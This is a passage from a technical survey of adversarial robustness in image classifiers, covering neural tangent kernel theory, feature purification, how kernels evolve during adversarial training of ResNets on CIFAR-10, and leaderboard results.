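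Wang, Mianjy and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But $C_0=25$ is close to $\sqrt{784}=28$, so the threshold also fits the simpler explanation that the ball must have a radius of order $\sqrt d$. Whether such a network is lazy depends on its width. At a width of 1,000, each neuron can move by 0.79, enough to switch up to 57% of the neurons on a given image. At a width of a million, each neuron can move by only 0.025, and at most 2% can switch. If the threshold stays at $25/\sqrt m$, a sufficiently wide network can be both robust and lazy.

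### Do the two theorems conflict?

Gao and colleagues prove that a robust network exists near initialisation, but Wang, Mianjy and colleagues suggest that an assumption behind this proof may be wrong. The table compares the two results.

| | Gao and colleagues, existence theorem | Wang, Mianjy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network | neurons in pairs that cancel, so the output is zero everywhere | independent neurons, output about 0.7 in size |
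| Ball | whole weight matrix within R, which depends on the data, the perturbation sets and ε | each neuron within $C_0/\sqrt m$, so the whole matrix within the constant $C_0$ |
| Data | N training inputs of length 1, with perturbation sets of different classes apart | any distribution of inputs of length 1 |
| Perturbation | any fixed sets that meet this condition | ℓ2 radius of order $1/\sqrt d$ |
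| Width | of order R⁴/ε², with no upper limit | from $d^{2.4}$ to about $\exp(d^{0.24})$ |
| Conclusion | some network in the ball has robust training loss of at most ε | every network in the ball has robust test error of at least 0.9 |

The vulnerability theorem applies to any input chosen independently of the starting weights. Training images are usually chosen this way, so the difference between training and test error does not explain the disagreement.

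The starting network matters much more. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues say that pairing the neurons may be an unimportant difference, but their proof relies on the random initial function having a large input gradient. In a paired network, the initial function is zero everywhere, so its gradient is also zero.

A simple example shows the consequence. Suppose a unit vector v separates the classes, so that $y\,(v\cdot x)\ge\gamma$ for every example. Start from a paired network and move each neuron by $a_jc\,v/\sqrt m$, where c is any positive number. A pair with shared starting weights w then contributes

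$$\frac1{\sqrt m}\Big[\sigma\Big(w\cdot x+\frac{c\,v\cdot x}{\sqrt m}\Big)-\sigma\Big(w\cdot x-\frac{c\,v\cdot x}{\sqrt m}\Big)\Big].$$

Since the ReLU never decreases, this contribution never has the opposite sign to $v\cdot x$. If at least one pair is active, the network classifies every input by which side of the hyperplane it is on, and no attack shorter than γ succeeds. The movement from initialisation can be as small as we like, and γ need not shrink with the dimension. The vulnerability theorem therefore doesn't extend to paired networks.

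With independent neurons, the same movement adds roughly $c\,(v\cdot x)/2$ to the random initial function. For CIFAR-10, an attack of 0.06 can push that initial function to about 0.7 + 0.06 × 39 ≈ 3.1 in the wrong direction. If γ = 0.16, the learned part is at least 0.05c after the attack, so c must be about 61. This constant is large but doesn't grow with the width, and a wide enough network can move this far while its kernel hardly changes.

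The vulnerability theorem therefore covers a much smaller ball around initialisation than the kernel regime does. Kernel-regime proofs fix R and let the width grow, and R can be as large as the data require. For example, Du and colleagues' bound on the movement of each neuron corresponds to a $C_0$ of order $N/\lambda_0$, which grows with the number of training examples. For independent neurons, the vulnerability theorem implies that R must grow at least in proportion to $\rho\sqrt d$ for the network to be robust. At CIFAR-10's usual perturbation budget, the formula rules out only R below about 1.6.

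The theorems are consistent with each other. In practice, networks usually start with independent weights, so training has to overcome a random initial function that is easy to attack. Starting from zero output removes this source of vulnerability, but it does not ensure that the learned function is robust, because fitting the perturbation sets may require a function with a very large kernel norm.

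### Feature purification

A stronger argument for feature learning needs data on which a network with fixed features fails even after the initial function is gone. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, construct such data with sparse coding, a common model of images and speech. Each input is

$$x=Mz+\xi,$$

where the columns of M are d perpendicular unit vectors, the features, and ξ is noise. Only about k of the d coordinates of z are non-zero, with k below $\sqrt d$, and these have sizes between $1/\sqrt k$ and 1. The label is the sign of $w^*\cdot z$, where all the coordinates of $w^*$ have a similar size.

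Without noise, a linear classifier can compute this label exactly. Its output is of order 1 and its input gradient has length $\|w^*\|$, of order $\sqrt d$, so a perturbation of order $1/\sqrt d$ flips it. This is the same ratio as in a random network. A more robust classifier ignores features that are nearly absent:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^d w_i^*\,(M_i\cdot x)\;\mathbb 1\Big[|M_i\cdot x|\ge\tfrac1{2\sqrt k}\Big],$$

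where $M_i$ is the i-th feature and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Only about k terms are active on a typical input, so the gradient has length of order $\sqrt k$. To switch on an absent feature, an attacker must spend at least $1/(2\sqrt k)$ of the budget. The classifier therefore withstands attacks much shorter than $1/\sqrt k$. For d = 3,072 and $k=d^{0.36}\approx18$, the two scales are 0.018 and 0.24. ReLU neurons with suitable biases can do this thresholding.

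Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training of a two-layer ReLU network finds most of this solution. Many neurons end up with weights along a single feature, plus a dense mixture of small contributions from nearly all the others. If every coefficient in the mixture has size b, the mixture adds only about b to a neuron's input on clean data, because few features are present and their signs vary. A perturbation of length ρ along the mixture gives all d terms the same sign and adds about $b\rho\sqrt d$. At $\rho=1/\sqrt k$, this is larger than the clean contribution by a factor of $\sqrt{d/k}$, or about 13 for the numbers above, and it pushes all the active neurons in the harmful direction.

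The network therefore classifies nearly all clean inputs correctly, but almost none after an attack of radius slightly below $1/\sqrt k$. More data doesn't help, so the cause is not overfitting. The harmful direction, $Mw^*$, depends on the data and not on the random starting weights, which explains why the same perturbation fools separately trained networks. In a random network, the shared direction $\sum_j a_jw_j$ is instead specific to that network.

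Adversarial training then removes the dense mixtures and leaves the main features almost unchanged, which is the "purification" in the paper's title. The proof shows that a network trained with FGM, a one-step gradient attack, resists every perturbation of the same radius. Training against a weak attack is therefore enough for robustness in this setting, which the convergence theorems could not guarantee.

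Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the tangent kernel of their network cannot reach meaningful robust accuracy at this radius, whatever algorithm trains them. The kernel model combines features fixed by the random starting weights, and it cannot set many small signals to zero at once. This lower bound seems to conflict with the universality that Gao and colleagues assume, which would let a kernel function of unlimited norm approximate even a smoothed version of the thresholded classifier. The two are compatible if the lower bound comes from the kernel model's limited size, since the network's width here is only slightly above d. In that case, the bound shows that feature learning is far more efficient on these data, but it does not determine what an enormously wide kernel model could do.

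### How far the construction carries

The training procedure differs from practice. The biases grow on a fixed schedule to roughly the right threshold, so the network doesn't have to learn it, and adversarial training starts from a network already trained in the ordinary way. But ordinary training uses the same biases and still gives a fragile network, so the schedule alone doesn't explain the gain in robustness.

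Assuming that the features are sparse and perpendicular is a stronger assumption. Allen-Zhu and Li tested it on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. After adversarial training, they could reconstruct images from sparse combinations of its first-layer features, using on average about 4% of the features or fewer. They also compared the weights of a 34-layer residual network before and after adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from above 80% to above 65%, while robust accuracy rose from 0% to above 42%. Corresponding weights before and after this training were strongly correlated, although both sets were almost unrelated to the initial weights.

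These measurements fit the idea that adversarial training adjusts learned features, but they don't show that fixed features must fail on images. Fu and Wang's kernel method reached 26.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without changing any features, whereas the sparse-coding theorem would allow almost none. Photographs may be only partly sparse in the theorem's sense, which would leave some robust signal that a kernel can use.

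*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion on another kind of structured data. Ordinary training leads a two-layer network to a fragile solution and adversarial training leads it to a robust one, again through changes in the learned features. Whether adversarial training improves on ordinary training depends on the data, however. The paper also notes that for linear models on a mixture of Gaussians with ℓ2 attacks, both methods converge in direction to the classifier with the largest margin.

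### Mean-field theory

Other theories replace the linear approximation with different assumptions. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, use mean-field theory, which treats the weights of a very wide random network statistically. They assume that during early training the weights remain independent Gaussian variables and only their variance changes. The number of training steps must be much smaller than the width. They make no assumptions about the data.

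Within each linear region, a ReLU network outputs $J(x)\,x+a(x)$ for some matrix J and vector a. Kumano and colleagues show that in a wide random network the entries of J are independent Gaussians with the same variance. From this they derive a bound on how far an attack can move the output, and they use the bound as the adversarial part of the training objective. The bound is proportional to ρ and contains the factor $\omega^{L/2}$, where L is the number of layers and ω grows with the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$.

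Lowering this bound shrinks the weights. In a ReLU network without skip connections, the variance after time t is

$$\sigma_w^2(t)=\Big(1-\frac{\rho\,b\,\omega_0^{L/2-1}}{2m}\,t\Big)\,\sigma_w^2(0),$$

where $\omega_0$ is the initial value of ω and b depends on the norms and on the input and output dimensions. Between the last layer and the first, the squared length of the gradient changes by a factor of $\omega^L$, so in a deep network the gradient can vanish even if ω falls only slightly below 1. Skip connections prevent this, and extra width slows it down. On MNIST with ρ = 0.3, a 20-layer network without skip connections failed to train at a width of 256 but trained at 512.

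This theory neither uses the tangent kernel nor describes feature learning. The weights keep their random structure, and at any fixed time the change in variance shrinks to zero as m grows, much as in lazy training. Kumano and colleagues report that some of their predictions diverge from the behaviour of real networks later in training. Their results explain why some networks cannot begin adversarial training, which is a different problem from the vulnerability of networks that have fitted the data.

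### A transformer that starts near zero

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, assume a very small initialisation and a simple model of the data instead of lazy training. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention mechanism sets how much weight each patch gets. In their model, one patch contains a signal, $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$ depending on the label, and the others contain Gaussian noise. The two signals are perpendicular to each other and to the noise, and have the same length $\|\mu\|$. The network has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer, and the attacker can move each patch by up to ρ in the ℓ2 norm.

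The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is $\|\mu\|$ divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The results also depend on the radius and on $d_h$, the internal dimension of the attention layer:

- If ρ is below about $\|\mu\|/\log d_h$, attention learns to favour the signal patch, much as in ordinary training. The proof needs $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be at least of order 1.
- If ρ is larger but still a limited fraction of $\|\mu\|$, the attack keeps attention almost uniform and the transformer acts as a linear model. It can still become robust, but $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ must be at least of order 1/ε for a training loss of ε, and training takes longer in proportion to the number of patches.
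- If ρ is at least $\|\mu\|$, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two cases, the network fits its training set under attack and has a robust test error of at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\,\big(1-\rho/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big)$$

for some constant C. The formula suggests that robustness is possible for any ρ below $\|\mu\|$, but the real limit is lower. The two signals are $\sqrt2\,\|\mu\|$ apart, so at $\rho=\|\mu\|/\sqrt2\approx0.71\|\mu\|$ an attacker can move either one to the point halfway between them. Every classifier then has a robust error of at least 50%. The second case can therefore hold only below 0.71‖μ‖.

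These networks tolerate perturbations far larger than $1/\sqrt d$ of the input's length, because the condition on $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ makes the signal at least about $1/\sqrt N$ times as long as a noise patch, and the theorem requires $d$ to be much larger than $N^2$. In the second case, the attention layer has learned nothing useful, but a linear model is still robust. On sparse-coding data, every linear classifier fails at the radius that a purified network withstands. In the theorem's data, however, the signal lies in a single strong direction, so a linear model that starts near zero can align with it, much as in the paired-network example.

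Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained this model on synthetic data with 1,024 dimensions, 16 patches and between 2 and 22 training examples. A boundary close to the predicted form, with $N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ constant, separated high from low test accuracy. But the experiments are well outside the conditions of the proof. With 22 examples, $d_h=128$ and a target loss of 0.01, the theorem requires a dimension of order $N^2d_h/\varepsilon^2$, or about 6 × 10⁸ before constants and logarithms. The main experiments also used an attack of only 0.05‖μ‖, which falls in the first case.

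## How kernels change when real networks are trained adversarially

Most of the results so far assume that the tangent kernel stays close to its value at initialisation. Researchers can check this by computing a finite network's tangent kernel from its weight gradients at any point in training. In wide two-layer networks with small learning rates, the assumption holds well enough to predict which perturbations will fool the network. In the residual networks used for images, the kernel changes greatly in the first few epochs and then much more slowly. A kernel frozen after this early phase produces far better classifiers than the initial one.

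### Attacks computed before training starts

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used the closed form for ordinary training to compute attacks. If the initial output is zero, the input gradient of the kernel model at time t is

$$\nabla f_t(x)=\nabla_x\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta t}\big)\,y,$$

and the FGSM attack moves x to $x-y\rho\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla f_t(x)$, where y in this last expression is the label of x. The formula needs only the architecture and the training data, so an attacker could use it without ever seeing the trained weights.

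One test of the linear approximation used two-layer ReLU networks with widths of 1,000 and 10,000, trained with the squared loss on MNIST and on the car and aeroplane classes of CIFAR-10. Throughout training, the loss gradients of the network and the kernel model pointed in very similar directions. Attacks computed from the kernel model lowered the network's accuracy about as much as attacks computed from the network itself, eventually to 0%.

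### Robust and non-robust features

The kernel model also splits into simpler parts. If the kernel matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and unit eigenvectors $v_i$, the fully trained model is the sum of the functions

$$f^{(i)}(x)=\frac{v_i\cdot y}{\lambda_i}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i .$$

Tsilivis and Kempe treat each function as a feature. They call it useful if its sign predicts the label better than guessing, and robust if it still does so under an FGSM attack aimed at that feature alone.

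Features with large eigenvalues tended to be robust. On CIFAR-10, the fourth feature seemed to capture an image's dominant colour and the fifth its horizontal edges. Many other features looked like noise to a human and predicted the label well, but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. Since a kernel model fits patterns with large eigenvalues first, it learns many robust features early and fragile ones later, which is another reason early stopping can help.

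A kernel model built from only the most robust features gained some robustness on cars and aeroplanes. But on all ten MNIST digits, no selection of features gave useful accuracy without losing robustness. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the features from ordinary training are unlikely to be enough and that something like adversarial training is needed.

### How to measure a moving kernel

A network with C classes has C outputs, and its kernel has an entry for every pair of images and every pair of outputs. Researchers usually average the C matrices that compare an output with itself. Each such matrix would have 2.5 billion entries for the full CIFAR-10 training set, so they use only a few hundred images when they recompute the kernel after each epoch.

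The usual distance between two kernel matrices is

$$S(K_1,K_2)=1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1^{\top}K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm. It is zero if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so it detects changes in the pattern of similarities but not in their overall size.

Effective rank measures how evenly the sum of the eigenvalues is spread among them. With $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$, it equals $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, which is near 1 if one eigenvalue dominates and N if all N are equal.

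Kernel specialisation measures how much better the kernel of one class's output aligns with that class's labels than the kernels of other classes do. The labels are represented by an ideal matrix that has a 1 wherever both images belong to the class and a 0 elsewhere. The measure is the kernel's similarity to this matrix, divided by the average similarity for the kernels of all classes. A value of 1 means the class's own kernel is no better aligned than the others are on average.

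Two kernels can be a small distance apart and still differ in an important way. In the earlier example with two training points, the clean and robust kernels are only 0.023 apart on this scale, but the quantity $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ in the error bounds is 38% higher for the robust kernel. This can happen because the distance depends mostly on large eigenvalues, while fitting the labels can depend on small ones.

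### Fast change in the first epochs

In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) tracked the kernel of ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network for 100 epochs, using clean images, images attacked by PGD within an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, or clean images for 50 epochs and attacked images for the other 50.

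The kernel changed rapidly at first and came close to its final form within 30 to 40 epochs, in both clean and adversarial training. Adversarial training produced a kernel with a higher effective rank and less specialisation by class than clean training did. When training switched from clean to attacked images at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, but much less than it had at the start.

Tsilivis and Kempe found the same two phases in a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The kernel changed more during adversarial training than during ordinary training, but settled sooner. In ordinary training, its norm kept growing until it was orders of magnitude larger than in adversarial training. They suggest that a robust network should less readily treat two images as similar.

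Tsilivis and Kempe found that the 20 largest eigenvalues made up a larger share of the adversarial kernel than of the ordinary one, whereas Loo and colleagues found that the adversarial kernel had a higher effective rank, which suggests that its eigenvalues are more evenly spread. These measures can disagree because the first squares the eigenvalues and the second does not. The studies also used different networks and radii.

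### Training on a frozen kernel

To find out what the kernel itself contributes, Loo and colleagues stopped training after t epochs and replaced the network by

$$f(x)=\big\langle\nabla_Wf(x;W_t),\,W-W_t\big\rangle .$$

This model is the network linearised around the weights $W_t$, without the output the network had already learned. Its output starts at zero and its kernel is fixed, so earlier training affects it only through that kernel. The running averages in the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, were also frozen because changing them would change the kernel.

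They then trained this model for another 100 epochs. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks at 4/255.

| Frozen kernel | Second stage of training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial weights | clean | 34.11% | 0.00% |
| initial weights | adversarial | 10.46% | 6.27% |
| after 100 clean epochs | clean | 85.06% | 41.41% |
| after 100 clean epochs | adversarial | 84.85% | 76.15% |
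| after 100 adversarial epochs | clean | 79.65% | 55.46% |
| after 100 adversarial epochs | adversarial | 81.23% | 57.50% |
| none (ordinary adversarial training) | | 81.58% | 51.77% |

The model that used the kernel from adversarial training was more robust than the network the kernel came from, even though the second stage used no attacks. The gain was similar on CIFAR-100, from 24.42% to 27.35%. Freezing the kernel after only ten adversarial epochs gave 62.09% on CIFAR-10.

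Clean training also produced a kernel that supported some robustness, though the result varied widely between runs (41.41%, with a standard deviation of 9.75). The clean-trained network itself had almost no robustness. Loo and colleagues explain the difference by when the fitting happens. A network's output accumulates from all the kernels it has had during training, and the network has nearly fitted the data by about epoch 30, so most of the fitting used fragile early kernels. The frozen model starts again from zero and fits everything with the late kernel.

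The initial kernel did badly in every test, but this may partly reflect a poor fit. Its clean accuracy of 34.11% is far below the 77.4% that Chizat and colleagues cite for a specially designed linearised network, and Adv-NTK, which also used an initial kernel, reached 26.79% robust accuracy at twice the radius. The experiment therefore shows that the initial kernel of ResNet-18 describes the trained network poorly, but not that every initial kernel fails.

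Attacks computed against a model with the initial kernel also had no effect on the fully trained ResNet-18, whereas Tsilivis and Kempe's kernel attacks worked well on wide two-layer networks. This is a problem when researchers compute attacks at initialisation and apply the results to practical networks, as Wu and colleagues do with their robust kernel and Fu and Wang with their frozen input gradient.

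### How far to trust the frozen-kernel results

Loo and colleagues' frozen adversarial kernel brought a weak baseline up to about the usual level of robust accuracy. At a radius of 8/255, it raised robust accuracy from 35.80% with ordinary adversarial training to 49.15%. Rice and colleagues' network still had 48.6% after robust overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a ResNet-18 reached 50.45% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone.

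The figure of 76.15% at 4/255 needs more caution. Loo and colleagues offer only tentative explanations for it, and they point out that PGD was designed for ordinary networks and may miss attacks on linearised ones. Missed attacks can inflate a score. For example, one entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, adds a new block to an existing robust network. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% once the testers added attacks computed on the original network. Similarly, one could test the frozen model on images made by attacking the network that supplied its kernel. Loo and colleagues report the reverse test, in which attacks computed on frozen models worked poorly against fully trained networks.

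In a further experiment, the same network after ten adversarial epochs, again with its learned output subtracted, was trained on clean images with the kernel free to change. With a very small learning rate, the kernel distance was only 0.014. Clean accuracy was about 82%, as with the frozen kernel, but robust accuracy was 44.99% instead of 62.09%. Either a slight change in the kernel removes much of the robustness, or PGD overestimates the robustness of the frozen model, and these measurements cannot show which.

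Tsilivis and Kempe linearised the network partway through adversarial training, keeping the output it had learned so far. Training continued without collapsing but made little further progress. The earlier they linearised, the larger the gap between clean and robust accuracy. A kernel that looks almost constant may therefore still be changing in ways that affect training.

### What a later kernel would mean for the theorems

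Parts of the theory could start from a kernel learned in the first epochs. The regret argument of Gao and colleagues needs the network to be nearly linear around its starting weights and a robust network to lie close by, but neither condition requires the starting weights to be random. A frozen model like Loo and colleagues' is exactly linear in its weights, so it meets the first condition. If a suitable robust solution lies near $W_t$, training can reach a loss close to that solution's, but a theorem would still have to show that such a solution exists.

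Other parts of the theory don't carry over as easily. Gao and colleagues' existence proof treats the neurons as independent random draws, which they no longer are after training. Error bounds based on $y^{\top}K^{-1}y$ assume that the kernel doesn't depend on the labels, but a learned kernel does. One could restore this independence by learning the kernel on one set of images and fitting the final model on another. Even then, the theory wouldn't cover the first epochs, when the network acquires its useful kernel. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* lists finite networks and evolving kernels as directions for future work.

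### A third stage, and cheaper training

In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tracked the kernel of a ResNet-18 over 200 epochs of adversarial training. They cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, as Rice and colleagues had done. The kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs, then barely changed until epoch 100. After the first cut, it changed sharply again and kept changing until the end of training.

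The third stage begins at about the point where robust overfitting began in Rice and colleagues' experiment. Fu and Wang explain robust overfitting with a fixed kernel, so this timing counts against their account. But it doesn't prove that the kernel change causes the overfitting, since the lower learning rate could cause both.

In the longer runs, effective rank was higher for adversarially trained networks before epoch 100, as in Loo and colleagues' results, but by the end PGD training, FGSM training and clean training all had similar values. Li and colleagues therefore argue that effective rank doesn't indicate robustness. Specialisation measured on attacked images was a better indicator, since the more robust networks had values close to 1. Li and colleagues suggest that these networks classify attacked images using features shared between classes.

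Li and colleagues found that different training methods led to nearly the same kernel in the first stage. They concluded that the early epochs could omit attacks, which increased the time per epoch from 25 seconds to 90. The table shows the results of training on clean images first and then switching to TE (temporal ensembling), a form of adversarial training that avoids robust overfitting. Robust accuracy is measured on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

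| Clean epochs before the switch | Training time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18,000 s | 81.93% | 50.50% |
| 100 | 11,500 s | 81.23% | 49.02% |
| 140 | 8,900 s | 81.43% | 47.20% |
| 160 | 7,600 s | 78.27% | 43.22% |

Under AutoAttack, the time savings reduced robustness modestly, by 1.5 percentage points when the time was cut by about a third and by 3.3 when it was cut by half, although Li and colleagues describe no loss. The savings are useful in practice, but they are weak evidence about kernels, because clean training might provide a good starting point for reasons unrelated to the kernel.

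Loo and colleagues proposed the opposite order, starting with a few adversarial epochs and then training on clean data with the kernel frozen. They estimate that a linearised epoch takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary clean one, but still less than an adversarial one. This schedule depends on the kernel staying fixed, whereas Li and colleagues keep training the whole network.

Li and colleagues also trained networks with initial weights drawn from either a Gaussian or a uniform distribution. The kernels changed in similar ways during training, but the final kernels differed even though the networks reached similar accuracies.

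### Cross-entropy loss and very long training

*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that the kernel must eventually move, at least in ordinary training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification (the logistic loss when there are two classes). At any finite width, the kernel of a fully connected or residual network does not stay close to its infinite-width limit as training time goes to infinity.

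A single training example shows why. Let $u=yf(x)$ be the margin and suppose the kernel value k stays constant. Under the logistic loss,

$$\dot u=\frac{k}{1+e^{u}},$$

so u grows roughly like $\log(kt)$ and never stops. A linearised network can produce an output of size u only if its weights travel a distance of at least $u/\sqrt k$. The weights therefore eventually leave any fixed ball around initialisation, and the kernel can no longer be expected to stay constant. With the squared loss, the error reaches zero and the weights come to rest.

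This drift can be extremely slow. For k = 2, the weights take until about t = 700,000 to travel a distance of 10, while the margin reaches 1 at about t = 1.4. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the rapid changes in the first ten epochs of ResNet-18. Tsilivis and Kempe cite earlier experiments that link early kernel change to large learning rates and to networks that are not very wide relative to their depth.

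The result also doesn't contradict theorems, such as Gao and colleagues', that fix the training time and then let the width grow. The result is for clean training, but adversarial training with cross-entropy should tend to diverge in the same way if the network can fit its training set under attack, because the loss reaches zero only as the attacked margins go to infinity. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) argues that a suitable change to the optimisation problem avoids the divergence and keeps the kernel of the network's output, before the final non-linearity, effectively constant throughout training.

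### Current robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

The networks in these kernel studies are small by current standards. In April 2026, the best RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 was a 2024 network with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4% robust accuracy after replacing that network's final layer with one that compares an image's features with an average for each class. Some of these averages come from the batch of images being classified, which makes the model harder to attack with gradients, so Wang used a special set of attacks. The original network scored 74.1% under these attacks, so the new layer added 2.3 percentage points.

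Data and model size explain much of the progress. The next table gives AutoAttack results at 8/255. All but the first come from RobustBench, which sometimes reports slightly lower figures from additional attacks. In the names of wide residual networks (WRN), the first number is the depth and the second is the width multiplier.

| Network | Synthetic training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
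| ResNet-18 | none | 50.45% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 58.50% |
| WRN-28-10 | 100 million | 63.38% |
| WRN-70-16 | none | 57.14% |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million | 66.10% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million, from a better generator | 70.69% |
| WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% |

With the same 100 million synthetic images, WRN-70-16 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the 18-layer network. Adding those images raised WRN-70-16's score by about 9 points, although the two training methods also differed in other ways. A better image generator added another 4.6 points with half as many images. Augmentation matters less on its own; a ResNet-18 with an improved augmentation strategy reached 52.48%, about 2 points above the first row.

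For a kernel fixed at initialisation, the best result described here is Adv-NTK's 26.79%, which is 47 points below the top of the leaderboard. About 23 of those points separate an ordinary ResNet-18 from the largest network and come from data, augmentation, model size and better training methods. Keeping the initial kernel explains only part of the other 24, because Adv-NTK also used only 12,000 images and a three-layer architecture. Fu and Wang tested it with PGD, so its accuracy under AutoAttack might be lower. In their own comparison with three-layer fully connected networks, the finite network was ahead by only 3.5 points. Fixing the kernel at initialisation could therefore lower accuracy by anywhere from a few points to most of the 24.

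More data would also be hard to use in an exact kernel method. A kernel matrix for 300 million images has 9 × 10¹⁶ entries, while a network can process the same images in small batches. Even networks may stop improving with scale. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), earlier scaling experiments on CIFAR-10 pointed to a plateau near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.
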